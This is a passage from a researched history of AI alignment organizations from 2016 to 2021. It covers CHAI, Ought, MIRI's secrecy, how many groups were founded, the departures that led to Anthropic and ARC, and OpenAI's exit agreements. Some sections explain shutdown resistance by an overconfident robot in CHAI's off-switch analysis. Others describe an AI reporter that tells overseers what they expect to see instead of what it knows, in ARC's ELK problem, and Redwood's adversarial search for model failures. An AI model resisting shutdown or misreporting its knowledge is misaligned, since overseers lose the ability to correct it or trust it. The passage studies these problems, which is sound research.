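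It is unclear whether Christiano supported the scaling. Ngo's "understanding" is that Christiano opposed it inside OpenAI and Irving supported it, but Ngo joined OpenAI only in 2021, after these decisions, and does not say who told him. Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from the years when Christiano worked there. Neither Christiano nor Irving was an author of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 papers, but this is weak evidence of their opinions, since by Ngo's account they disagreed. Christiano's team used the results of the scaling in 2020.

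Christiano told Patel (2023), in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that slower AI development was on balance quite good, though he thought alignment work reduced the risk of an AI takeover enough to justify some acceleration. But in a passage that Ngo quotes, he argued that slowing the growth of AI models would lead to faster growth later, from a lower starting point. Neither of these later statements shows what he said to colleagues in 2019. Researchers still dispute whether the safety teams' work was good for the world.

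Irving's support for scaling is better documented. Ngo quotes Irving's recollection, from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, that the team struggled for a while to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Irving was still at OpenAI when Ziegler and colleagues published their GPT-2 experiment in September 2019, and by 2020 he was at DeepMind.

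DeepMind had paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Hassabis thought that a system trained only on language would lack any connection to the real world, and the few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to need some kind of body, even a virtual one. Irving wrote an internal paper called "Language Is Enough", which repeated his argument from OpenAI that people already understand the world, so the text they write contains much of that understanding. He also knew that OpenAI had models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, but he couldn't tell his new colleagues. By Mallaby's account, he urged them to catch up, and his arrival was the deciding factor in DeepMind's decision to try.

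In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others took over the scaling, and Irving then led the development of Sparrow, which used human feedback to make a language model better at conversation. Hassabis later said he had expected this to fail because it seemed too easy.

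## Independent foundings from 2016 to 2020, and whether lab hiring slowed them

While OpenAI and DeepMind built up their safety teams, alignment research also grew outside them, mostly at universities and at MIRI. Ought was the only new independent organization that clearly began paying people to do technical alignment research between 2016 and 2020, although a few others might count under a looser definition.

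### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The largest new group outside the labs was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell opened at Berkeley in August 2016 with seven other professors from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) lists nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate students and postdocs, and five support staff.

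Russell objected to what he called the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that its designers give it. He wanted machines that try to satisfy people's preferences without being sure what those preferences are, and that learn about them from people's behavior. CHAI's researchers turned this into a mathematical problem called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.

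One result showed how a robot could have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose the robot has a plan with a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the owner 10 points. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2 points. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it proposes the plan and leaves the owner free to switch it off, and the owner allows good plans and stops bad ones, the expected value is 6 points, because the owner removes the possible loss.

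The robot loses that reason if it is certain that it knows what its owner wants, because it then learns nothing new from the owner's decision. Russell acknowledged that a robot with badly chosen starting assumptions could become certain and wrong, and would then resist being switched off. He called the result a partial solution to corrigibility as MIRI had defined it.

Other work at CHAI overlapped with the labs' research. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed that a machine can learn about people's preferences from the state of a room, without watching anyone. An unbroken vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over. Such inferences could help a machine avoid side effects, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Adam Gleave and colleagues found that AI systems that seemed reliable in ordinary tests could fail badly against an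 opponent trained to exploit them.

CHAI was an alternative to the labs for a researcher who wanted to work on both machine learning and alignment. It does not count as an independent founding because it is a university group.

### Ought

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought as a nonprofit to study how machine learning could help people think. In May 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it $525,000, according to Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2018)*. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, gave a separate grant. Open Philanthropy expected the two grants to let Ought hire up to three people and to last one to three years, depending on how quickly it hired. Ought received another $1 million from Open Philanthropy in November 2019 and $1.59 million in early 2020.

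OpenAI's experiments on iterated amplification had left open whether people could break real problems into useful parts. Ought tested this with human participants. In one experiment, relay teams worked on math problems, and in another, people judged arguments one step at a time. Owain Evans of FHI, who also worked at Ought, took part in both projects.

Ought's history complicates the claim that lab hiring slowed foundings, because joining OpenAI did not stop Christiano from helping to start an independent organization. While employed there, he was one of Ought's first two major funders and sat on its board. Ought was also testing ideas he had developed. He might have supported it wherever he worked, and there is no evidence that his OpenAI salary paid for the grant.

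### Support, training and volunteer groups

Several other new groups helped alignment researchers or trained new ones. Andrew Critch, who worked at MIRI and then at CHAI, created the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in February 2017. He asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund then run by one person, for $50,000. The first payment was $14,838, according to the fund's *March 2017* (2017).

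In its proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) described a staff of one volunteer director, a part-time operations manager and a part-time computer consultant, plus a few contractors. The director was a full-time safety researcher who wanted to spend no more than one day a week on BERI. BERI offered researchers help with jobs such as typesetting papers and drawing illustrations. A student who had been maintaining CHAI's website said BERI's web developer now did it faster, which left her more time to learn about AI safety.

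BERI soon grew much larger. Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million to its grants program in December 2017, and his total support had passed $7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In 2019 Open Philanthropy also paid BERI to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI. These engineers did technical work, but for a university center, so BERI is best treated as a support organization.

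The first AI Safety Camp met in Gran Canaria in April 2018, and its organizers then ran about two a year. In 2020, Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn launched AI Safety Support, which offered mentoring and online discussion days. Another group, RAISE, tried to build an online course on AI safety and shut down in 2019. All three tried to increase the number of people able to do alignment research, which suggests their founders thought there were too few.

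EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers, including Connor Leahy, who wanted to build open language models similar to GPT-3. Leahy had made his own copy of GPT-2 the year before. According to Timelines Wiki, he decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI staff and to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, who argued that AI developers needed to establish safety norms before someone built something truly dangerous. EleutherAI later published its own models, which people outside the labs could use for experiments.

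### MIRI's growth and its turn to secrecy

Much of the growth among independent organizations was at MIRI, which planned to spend about $3 million more in 2019 than it had in 2016. That increase was nearly six times Open Philanthropy's first grant to Ought. Donors could therefore support alignment research outside the labs and universities without anyone founding a new organization.

In November 2018 Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private unless it decided there was a good reason to share it. MIRI worried that some of its ideas might help other people build more capable AI.

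The policy made MIRI harder to assess. Larks, a writer who published annual reviews of alignment research for donors, discussed this problem in the 2018 and 2019 reviews. MIRI later gave the policy as one possible reason its 2019 fundraiser brought in less money, along with the fall in cryptocurrency prices since 2017. Secrecy may also have discouraged people from starting new organizations, because outsiders could no longer read most of MIRI's current work and build on it. There is no direct evidence that this stopped anyone from starting one.

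### How many organizations were there?

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed about 70 technical AI safety groups and the year each began. He dated 11 to the five years from 2016 to 2020, nine to 2021 alone and 14 to 2022, which appears to be a large increase.

One of the 11 early groups is OpenAI, and seven are university groups. The other three are Truthful AI, CORAL and EleutherAI, and there are reasons to doubt that any of them counts as an independent founding from those years.

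McAleese dated Truthful AI, Owain Evans's research nonprofit in Berkeley, to 2016, when Evans was at FHI. The date may come from Evans's list of researchers he has mentored since 2016, but he did not begin mentoring the two who now work at Truthful AI until 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Owain Evans Research Group AI Evaluations Research* announced a grant of $1,171,120 to a "new AI safety research group" under his leadership. The group planned to test whether AI models had dangerous capabilities, a subject that attracted little attention in 2016.

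CORAL, which McAleese dated to 2017, consists of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. They are developing a mathematical theory of learning agents and eventually aim to prove that alignment methods work under stated assumptions. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in a year but gave no founding date. Some of the money had gone to Kosoy personally rather than to the group. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo introduced Kosoy as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. Kosoy may therefore have been doing this research for years before CORAL became an organization.

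McAleese also left out Ought, and he dated Redwood Research to 2021, the year it announced itself. Nate Thomas and Bill Zito seem to have started working at Redwood in 2019, though it is unclear whether they were already doing alignment research. The Median Group, a nonprofit that included two former MIRI researchers, started in early 2018. Its work on AI, which included a model of AI progress and a rough estimate of whether reinforcement learning could produce AGI, was closer to forecasting than to alignment.

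The following table shows whether each group paid at least one person to work mainly on technical alignment research between 2016 and 2020.

| Organization | People involved | McAleese's date | Likely start | Independent founding, 2016 to 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Andreas Stuhlmüller | Not listed | By 2018 | Yes |
| Redwood Research | Nate Thomas, Bill Zito | 2021 | 2019 | Uncertain; early work unclear |
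| CORAL | Vanessa Kosoy, Alex Appel | 2017 | Unknown | Uncertain; perhaps one researcher on grants |
| EleutherAI | Connor Leahy and other volunteers | 2020 | 2020 | Uncertain; volunteers at first |
| Median Group | Two former MIRI researchers and others | Not listed | 2018 | Uncertain; mostly forecasting |
| Truthful AI | Owain Evans | 2016 | Years later | No |
| BERI | Andrew Critch | Not listed | 2017 | No; support for researchers |
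| AI Safety Camp | Volunteer organizers | Not listed | 2018 | No; training |

This gives one clear case and four uncertain ones. The true number could be a little higher. McAleese compiled his list in 2025 by using Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organizations and then visiting their websites. This method is more likely to miss groups that closed or changed their names, so the list undercounts groups from the early years. One commenter said the list also left out many Chinese groups.

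Some of the university dates are wrong too. McAleese dated David Krueger's Cambridge group to 2016, but Krueger was still at Mila in Montreal in 2020. McAleese also listed Jacob Steinhardt's group under 2016, but Steinhardt was at Stanford that year and moved to Berkeley later.

McAleese's counts for 2021 and 2022 also need correcting. Without the labs and university groups, his list has six organizations for 2021 and eight for 2022, but these include MATS (which mainly trains researchers), Epoch AI (a forecasting group) and Stephen Byrnes (an individual researcher). Removing them leaves four and seven, or three and seven if Redwood belongs in 2019. So the change after 2020 is real, though the exact numbers are uncertain.

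### Was the growth unusually slow?

Very few independent alignment organizations were founded before the labs began hiring. McAleese's list includes only two founded by 2015, MIRI in 2000 and GoodAI, a company, in 2014. One to five foundings in the next five years would be an increase in the rate, so if lab hiring had an effect, it kept the rate from rising faster.

McAleese found that an exponential curve with growth of 24% a year fitted the number of technical organizations from 2010 to 2025. Growth at that rate adds few organizations at first, because five groups gain about one in a year, while 50 gain 12. If the field was growing steadily from a very small base, the low numbers before 2020 need no special explanation.

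The early years can be compared with this rate. McAleese's list has five groups of all kinds at the end of 2015, including DeepMind and FHI. At 24% a year, five groups would become

5 × 1.24⁵ ≈ 14.7

by the end of 2020. McAleese's own dates give 16. Moving Truthful AI, CORAL and the groups led by Krueger and Steinhardt to later years, and adding Ought, brings the total down to 13. That is about two groups fewer than the curve implies, and the uncertainty over dates is at least as large.

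But the curve cannot rule out an effect from hiring, because McAleese fitted it to the same years that are in dispute. If the labs had held back foundings until 2020 and people leaving the labs had then started many organizations, the number of groups would also have risen slowly at first and quickly later. Growth was not steady either. By McAleese's dates, the number of groups rose by 56% a year, from 16 at the end of 2020 to 39 two years later, and then by a little over 20% a year until 2025.

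McAleese's staff figures are even less useful for this purpose, because his curve gives each organization its 2025 size from the year it began. It counts 15 full-time safety researchers at OpenAI in 2016, while Sebastian Farquhar, writing for AI Impacts, estimated no more than 1.5 for that year. Some of the 2025 figures are also doubtful. McAleese gave CHAI 10 researchers, but someone who works there estimated 18.

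McAleese also listed groups working on AI policy, governance and advocacy. These groups are a more informative comparison because they did not depend on the few people who could do technical alignment research.

| | 2016 to 2020 | Per year | 2021 and 2022 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical groups | 11 | 2.2 | 23 | 11.5 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy groups | 13 | 2.6 | 6 | 3.0 |

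New policy groups appeared at nearly the same rate in both periods, while the rate for technical groups rose fivefold. A general lack of interest or money before 2021 would probably have affected both kinds of group. This suggests that something particular to technical work held it back before 2021 or helped it afterwards.

Lab hiring is one possible explanation, and the arrival of large language models is another. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers outside the labs had a much more capable system to study, and more people believed that AGI might come soon. Funders may also have changed their minds about which technical projects to support. The policy list is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes broad institutions such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

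### The supply of researchers

The case that hiring slowed foundings depends mainly on how few experienced people there were. At the end of 2016, MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had roughly 11 to 13 full-time technical safety researchers. In a group that small, the choices of one or two people mattered. Christiano had his own research program and the trust of the largest funder, and both he and Dario Amodei founded organizations after leaving OpenAI.

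The labs also hired people a new organization might have wanted as junior staff. Evans lists 12 researchers he mentored between 2016 and 2018. Six of them later worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, including Richard Ngo, Zac Kenton and Girish Sastry. William Saunders, another of the six, was first author of Ought's 2020 report on judging arguments before he worked at OpenAI. The group is small and had one mentor, so the proportion may have been different elsewhere. Still, these cases show that the labs and the independent organizations were recruiting some of the same people.

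However, people who stayed outside the labs also seem to have founded few organizations, which suggests that the labs were not the main obstacle. None of the other six researchers on Evans's list appears to have started an alignment organization by 2020. Of four former students whom Russell singled out for their promise in 2020, only Shah was going to DeepMind. The other three, Dorsa Sadigh, Jaime Fisac and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had become professors or accepted professorships at Stanford, Princeton and MIT. Sadigh also helped run Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which had a website by October 2018.

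Universities therefore competed with new nonprofits for researchers, as the labs did, and funders encouraged this. Open Philanthropy wrote in explaining its grant to CHAI that successful efforts to build new fields had very often included creating academic centers. Between 2018 and 2020 it also gave fellowships to 25 young AI researchers, and more than 380 people applied for the last ten places. A promising student could get several years of funding to continue at a university, but nobody offered a similar program for founding a nonprofit.

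Critch's experience with BERI suggests that management work was another constraint on founding organizations. He founded BERI but kept his research job and hoped that a deputy would take over most of the management. Someone who wanted to spend their time on research had good reason to avoid running payroll and raising money, even without a job offer from a lab.

### Money and other constraints

Founding a large organization was difficult even for a senior academic. When Russell discussed CHAI with Open Philanthropy, he already had about $2.1 million from three other funders, although $1.5 million of it would arrive over ten years. He had committed or would soon commit most of the total, so he did not have enough left to start a center. Few alignment researchers in 2016 had a similar reputation, so most could expect fundraising to be harder.

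Smaller sums were easier to get, but they suited individuals. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund made 23 grants totaling $923,150, an average of about $40,000. About half the money went to AI safety work. In the fund's two later rounds that year, every AI safety grant except those to AI Safety Camp went to an individual. A $40,000 grant could support one researcher for part of a year, or perhaps a whole one, but not a team.

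Later founders have had much more help. Kairos, which has trained and supported AI safety researchers since 2024, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for two years of work, including helping people start new organizations. That $25 million a year is more than twice what Farquhar expected the entire field to spend in 2017.

These constraints affected some researchers more than others. Christiano could probably have paid for a small team and the modest computing his early experiments needed. Lack of access would have been a more serious obstacle for someone who wanted to study the most capable language models in 2019 or 2020. Lab hiring explains more convincingly why Christiano founded nothing in those years than why less established researchers founded so little.

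### A simple counterfactual

A rough calculation can show how large the effect of hiring might have been. Suppose 20 people joined the labs from outside between 2016 and 2020 to work on alignment. Neither lab has published a list, but papers and interviews from those years identify at least 15 members of the safety teams, some of whom may have moved from other jobs at the same lab. Suppose also that each new organization would have had two founders and three employees, the most Ought expected to hire with its first grants.

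| Share of lab hires who found something instead | Founders | New organizations | Other staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The share of lab hires who would otherwise have founded something is the hardest part to estimate. None of the six researchers on Evans's list who did not go to the labs founded anything, nor did the three CHAI students who became professors, but nine people are too few to establish a rate. The best-known lab hires were also more likely than a typical student to have founded something. But many of the others, such as Daniel Ziegler, were not obvious founders, and Irving and Amodei could probably have stayed at Google.

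Amodei is also a doubtful addition to the count, because he later helped found Anthropic, which is itself a frontier lab. If he had left OpenAI sooner to do the same, he would have helped create another lab rather than an independent organization.

A share of 10% to 20% therefore seems more plausible than 50%. It would have produced one or two more organizations in five years. This could have doubled or tripled the total, since only one founding from the period is certain, but the total would still have been far below the ten or eleven independent organizations of 2021 and 2022.

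One or two small teams could probably have found staff. If Christiano had been leading a nonprofit, Ziegler, who preferred the approach of OpenAI's safety team to MIRI's, might have gone there. The most obvious downside is that OpenAI's safety team would have lost its leader and perhaps some of its recruits.

Five new organizations would have been much harder to staff. They would have needed 25 people, including founders, which is about twice as many full-time researchers as MIRI and the labs had at the end of 2016. MIRI had money to spare in 2017 and still grew less than it had planned. The labs would also have kept recruiting. After the first one or two, new organizations would probably have taken many of their staff from MIRI, CHAI or Ought, so the number of organizations would have grown faster than the amount of research.

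The real number could be larger, because this calculation ignores that a successful nonprofit in 2017 might have trained future founders or shown other researchers that they could raise money. The calculation also leaves out the help that lab employees gave to people outside, such as Christiano's support for Ought. There is too little evidence to estimate either effect.

Funders' records of rejected proposals, or interviews with early recruits about the jobs and projects they turned down, would be better evidence of whether potential founders chose the labs instead. So far, nobody has shown that a particular researcher gave up plans to found an independent organization in order to join OpenAI or DeepMind.

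Christiano remains the most likely case of lab hiring delaying a founding. He was at first the only member of the Alignment Research Center when he started it in 2021, so a shortage of staff would not necessarily have stopped him from doing the same in 2017. If he would otherwise have founded it then, OpenAI's job offer delayed it by about four years.

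## The departures of 2020 and 2021, and the founding of Anthropic and ARC

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project, which OpenAI (2020) expected to focus more on research and less on products. The project became Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI in building AI models. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical work on alignment.

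### Who left

Amodei had told colleagues at a staff meeting earlier in December that he was leaving. His sister Daniela, who had managed engineers and helped lead the language model project, left the same month. Jack Clark, who worked on policy, and Chris Olah, who led interpretability research, announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. Tom Brown, Ben Mann, Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan, who had all worked on GPT-3, left at about the same time. Nicholas Joseph followed in January and Amanda Askell in February, according to commenters in the online discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, reported that nearly a dozen people left besides the two Amodeis.

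Many of these people had worked on building language models rather than on alignment. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, four of whom had worked at OpenAI (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and John Schulman), and by the spring of 2021 only Schulman was still there.

### The reasons Amodei and his colleagues gave

In December 2020 nobody publicly mentioned a disagreement. Amodei told his colleagues that he was proud of their work and that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to working with the new project and that OpenAI's focus on safety had never been stronger. Mira Murati took charge of research, products and partnerships, which OpenAI said would help integrate safety with the rest of its work.

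Amodei went further in early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that he and his future cofounders had been among the first to see that simple algorithms kept getting better at all kinds of tasks with more computation and data. They had measured this on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and predicted that it would continue up to $10 billion. OpenAI's leaders generally agreed, but they and Amodei differed over what to do about it. Amodei thought that such important systems had to be predictable and safe, and that developers had to consider how people and governments would use them. He felt that OpenAI's leaders were not taking this seriously, but he declined to go into detail.

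In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann, who also cofounded Anthropic, recalled Altman saying that OpenAI had three tribes, for safety, research and startup work, and that they needed to keep one another in check. Mann thought this was the wrong way to run an organization whose mission was to make AGI safe. He and the others who left felt that OpenAI didn't put safety first when it conflicted with other things.

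According to The Decoder, Amodei has also said he left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders' sincerity, not because of a technical disagreement. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. In June 2026 he asked a Bloomberg interviewer why anyone would argue with a person "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026).

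According to *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei objected to Altman's lack of transparency about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He also thought Altman misled people by telling them what they wanted to hear, and that they found out too late. Because Amodei thought AI might devastate civilization, he considered this behavior dangerous as well as dishonest.

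### The struggle over who ran OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal's account, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, contains much more about power and credit. Amodei had considered quitting as early as 2017. An adviser he had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate, and Greg Brockman turned this into a fundraising idea in which OpenAI might sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason.

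In 2018, after Elon Musk left OpenAI, Dario Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge. He soon learned that Altman had also told those two that they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Dario later kept Brockman off the language model project, and Daniela Amodei offered to step down from leading it rather than let Brockman join. Dario also felt that Altman gave him too little credit, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without telling him.

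In 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board criticism of him. They denied it and called in the executive he had named as his source, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Late that year Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario replied that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

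Sutskever remembered some of this similarly. In a 2023 memo to board members, he complained that Altman had taken no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In October 2025, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman should have rejected these conditions outright, but admitted that he didn't know precisely what they were (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He was also an interested party, because he and Amodei had jointly set the direction of OpenAI's research.

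At the trial in May 2026, Altman denied being dishonest (Fortune, 2026). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her testimony supports Amodei's complaint, but it does not show that Amodei left because of that complaint. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*), but it was ruling on Musk's claims, and Amodei was not a party to the case.

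Amodei's final demands fit both concern for safety and ambition, so it would be a mistake to choose between these explanations. Someone who thought his employer was careless with a dangerous technology would want control over its research, and so would someone who merely wanted a bigger job. A memo Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI is better evidence that he disagreed with its leaders about what the company was for. In it, he contrasted "market" companies such as OpenAI, which hope to do good by selling useful products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

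When he wrote the memo, Amodei was already planning a company that would need staff and investors, so he had something to gain from drawing the contrast. He has much more to gain from it now. By 2026, people inside Anthropic were describing its brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals.

### Another frontier lab

Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter. They have a lot of freedom in how they do this, and only shareholders can sue them over it. Such a company can raise money from investors and give its staff shares, and it has no cap on profits like the one OpenAI adopted in 2019.

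The founders' beliefs about scaling made a charity an unlikely choice. If models improved with more computation, studying safety on the best ones would require spending roughly as much as the other labs. Anthropic's first funding announcement, listed by Gwern, was for $124 million, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder, led the investment. This was about 26 times what MIRI had expected to spend in 2019, and four times Open Philanthropy's whole grant to OpenAI.

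Asked at the Council on Foreign Relations whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing, Amodei gave several examples of the company putting safety first. He said it had paid for Olah's interpretability research for about four years before the work had any commercial value, and had published the results. Shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he said, Anthropic also delayed its first Claude model by about six months because its leaders were unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race.

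OpenAI's prediction that Anthropic would focus less on products did not hold for long. By March 2026 investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $300 billion each, and both were preparing to go public. Christiano had wanted few groups to build advanced AI, but Anthropic, the largest organization to come out of the departures, added another. It gave alignment researchers another employer, but it also competed with nonprofits for them, as OpenAI and DeepMind had.

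OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and within days discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

### Christiano's reasons for leaving

Christiano left OpenAI but did not join Anthropic. In his question session in April 2021, he said he had left largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He had generally expected to return to that work eventually, and he did not think OpenAI was the best place for it. He said he would probably have gone sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team.

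The other departures also affected his decision. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had left, so he had less reason to stay and more to gain from talking to people outside. The reorganization that followed seemed like a good time to hand over his team, though he admitted this might be a rationalization. He said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left when the others did, but that several important coincidences were involved.

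These answers help explain why OpenAI may have delayed ARC by four years. Irving had moved to DeepMind by 2020, so perhaps a year of the delay arose because someone had to run the team. For much of the rest, Christiano was trying to build a group that applied alignment methods to the most advanced models. He could not have done that at a small theoretical nonprofit, so founding ARC earlier would have meant giving up some of that work.

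He gave himself roughly even odds of finding an algorithm that, on paper, looked as if it should align powerful systems. He thought most people around him considered this unlikely but were still excited for him to try. He also listed questions he thought researchers had written too little about, including what people could verify about a machine learning system and how alien its knowledge might be. ARC's first research problem grew out of questions like these.

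### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a description of a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The problem is how to train an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check.

They imagined a diamond in a vault whose security equipment is so complicated that only an AI can operate it. One part of the AI, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the vault's cameras will show after any series of actions. Another part searches many possible series and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people, which normally means the diamond is still in place at the end.

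A burglar could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect. The search may even favor actions that allow this, because it selects only for how the video looks. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor may have had to model what the burglar would do. In that case, it contains the information people need, but in a form they cannot read.

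ARC wanted to train an additional component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, but it can learn to do well on those cases either by translating the predictor's internal state into answers or by working out what a person watching the video would believe.

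| What happens | What the video shows | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates a viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A burglar takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A burglar takes it and leaves a photograph | Diamond in place | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters score perfectly on the first two rows. Adding examples like the third row does not help if people can't recognize the trick, because they will label the answer "yes" and train the reporter to imitate their judgments. RLHF has the same problem.

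ARC looked for a training method that would produce the translator even in the worst case. One researcher would propose a method, and another would try to describe a plausible situation in which it failed. One such situation was enough to reject the method. For example, developers could favor the simplest reporter that fits the data, but if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, translating its knowledge may be more complicated than imitating a viewer. Developers could instead favor the reporter that needs the least computation, on the theory that simulating a person's reasoning is slow, but this fails if translation is even slower.

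ARC found no method that passed this test. In early 2022 it held a contest, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes, but no entry solved the problem.

ARC used a worst-case standard because nobody could be confident what future systems would be like inside, and a method that works in the worst case would not depend on guessing correctly. Critics could reasonably object that a method that fails in an imagined situation may still work on the systems people actually build, and that an experiment might show this sooner than a theoretical argument.

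None of this work needed a large model or much computing. ARC's theoretical research could have started with a few salaries, although ARC also began a project to test AI models for dangerous abilities, which later became a separate organization. Christiano already had a research program and Open Philanthropy's trust in 2017, though he also brought ideas and a reputation from OpenAI. So while he clearly left a lab to found a nonprofit, it is less clear that the lab made the nonprofit possible.

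### Redwood Research

The departures played a smaller part in the founding of Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley. None of its founders, Nate Thomas, Bill Zito and Buck Shlegeris, appears to have left a permanent job at OpenAI or DeepMind to start it. Thomas and Zito seem to have begun more than a year before Amodei left. Shlegeris came from MIRI, though he had also co-written the OpenAI safety team's paper on iterated amplification.

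People from OpenAI helped Redwood after it was founded. Christiano joined its board, and Daniel Ziegler worked there. Ziegler was first author on a 2022 paper about Redwood's first large project, an attempt to stop a language model from ever continuing a story with someone getting hurt.

The team trained a second model to block violent passages, paid people to find ones that it missed, and trained it again on those. Afterwards, people using Redwood's search tool needed 26 minutes on average to find another failure, up from 13, but the model was still far from the near-perfect reliability that the team wanted.

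The stories came from an adapted version of GPT-Neo, which EleutherAI's volunteers had released in 2021. GPT-Neo was larger than any language model OpenAI had made available for download at the time. Redwood benefited from Ziegler's experience at a lab, but it also had the kind of model to experiment on that outside groups had lacked a few years earlier. Redwood might well have done similar work even if Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI.

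### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years the public did not know that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements restricting what they could say. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in May 2024, in a report that Willison quotes. Former employees could not criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares in the company's profits that they had already earned. This equity was probably worth millions of dollars for many people.

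More than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements with OpenAI, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an attempt to list the company's former staff. It at first found only five who said publicly that OpenAI had released them. Its list of people who might be bound included Clark at Anthropic and Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign even though the equity he stood to lose made up 85% of his family's net worth.

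After Piper's report, OpenAI told former employees that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also promised not to enforce the ban on criticism. Some agreements may have stayed in force because they bound both sides, and Anthropic's leaders probably had this kind.

Christiano first discussed the matter publicly in September 2026, when someone asked him about it after he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He said he had signed the standard agreement, but he disagreed with the questioner's account of its legal and practical effects. He also said he held no OpenAI equity and had held none when he joined the government.

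His answers in 2021 should therefore be read with some caution. He explained his departure without criticizing OpenAI's leaders, but he had signed an agreement not to criticize them, and his readers did not know that. The lack of criticism therefore doesn't show whether he had complaints. His later work is better evidence, because he said he wanted to do theory and ARC's first major publication was theoretical. The agreement also did not require him to praise OpenAI, yet he said its alignment work still seemed promising and that people excited by it should consider applying.

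The change in Amodei's explanations is harder to interpret. His friendly farewell in 2020 came while Daniela was leading negotiations over the terms of his group's exit. He gave sharper accounts years later, when Anthropic was one of OpenAI's main competitors. He may have held back at first, or the rivalry may have affected his memory.

### The teams left behind

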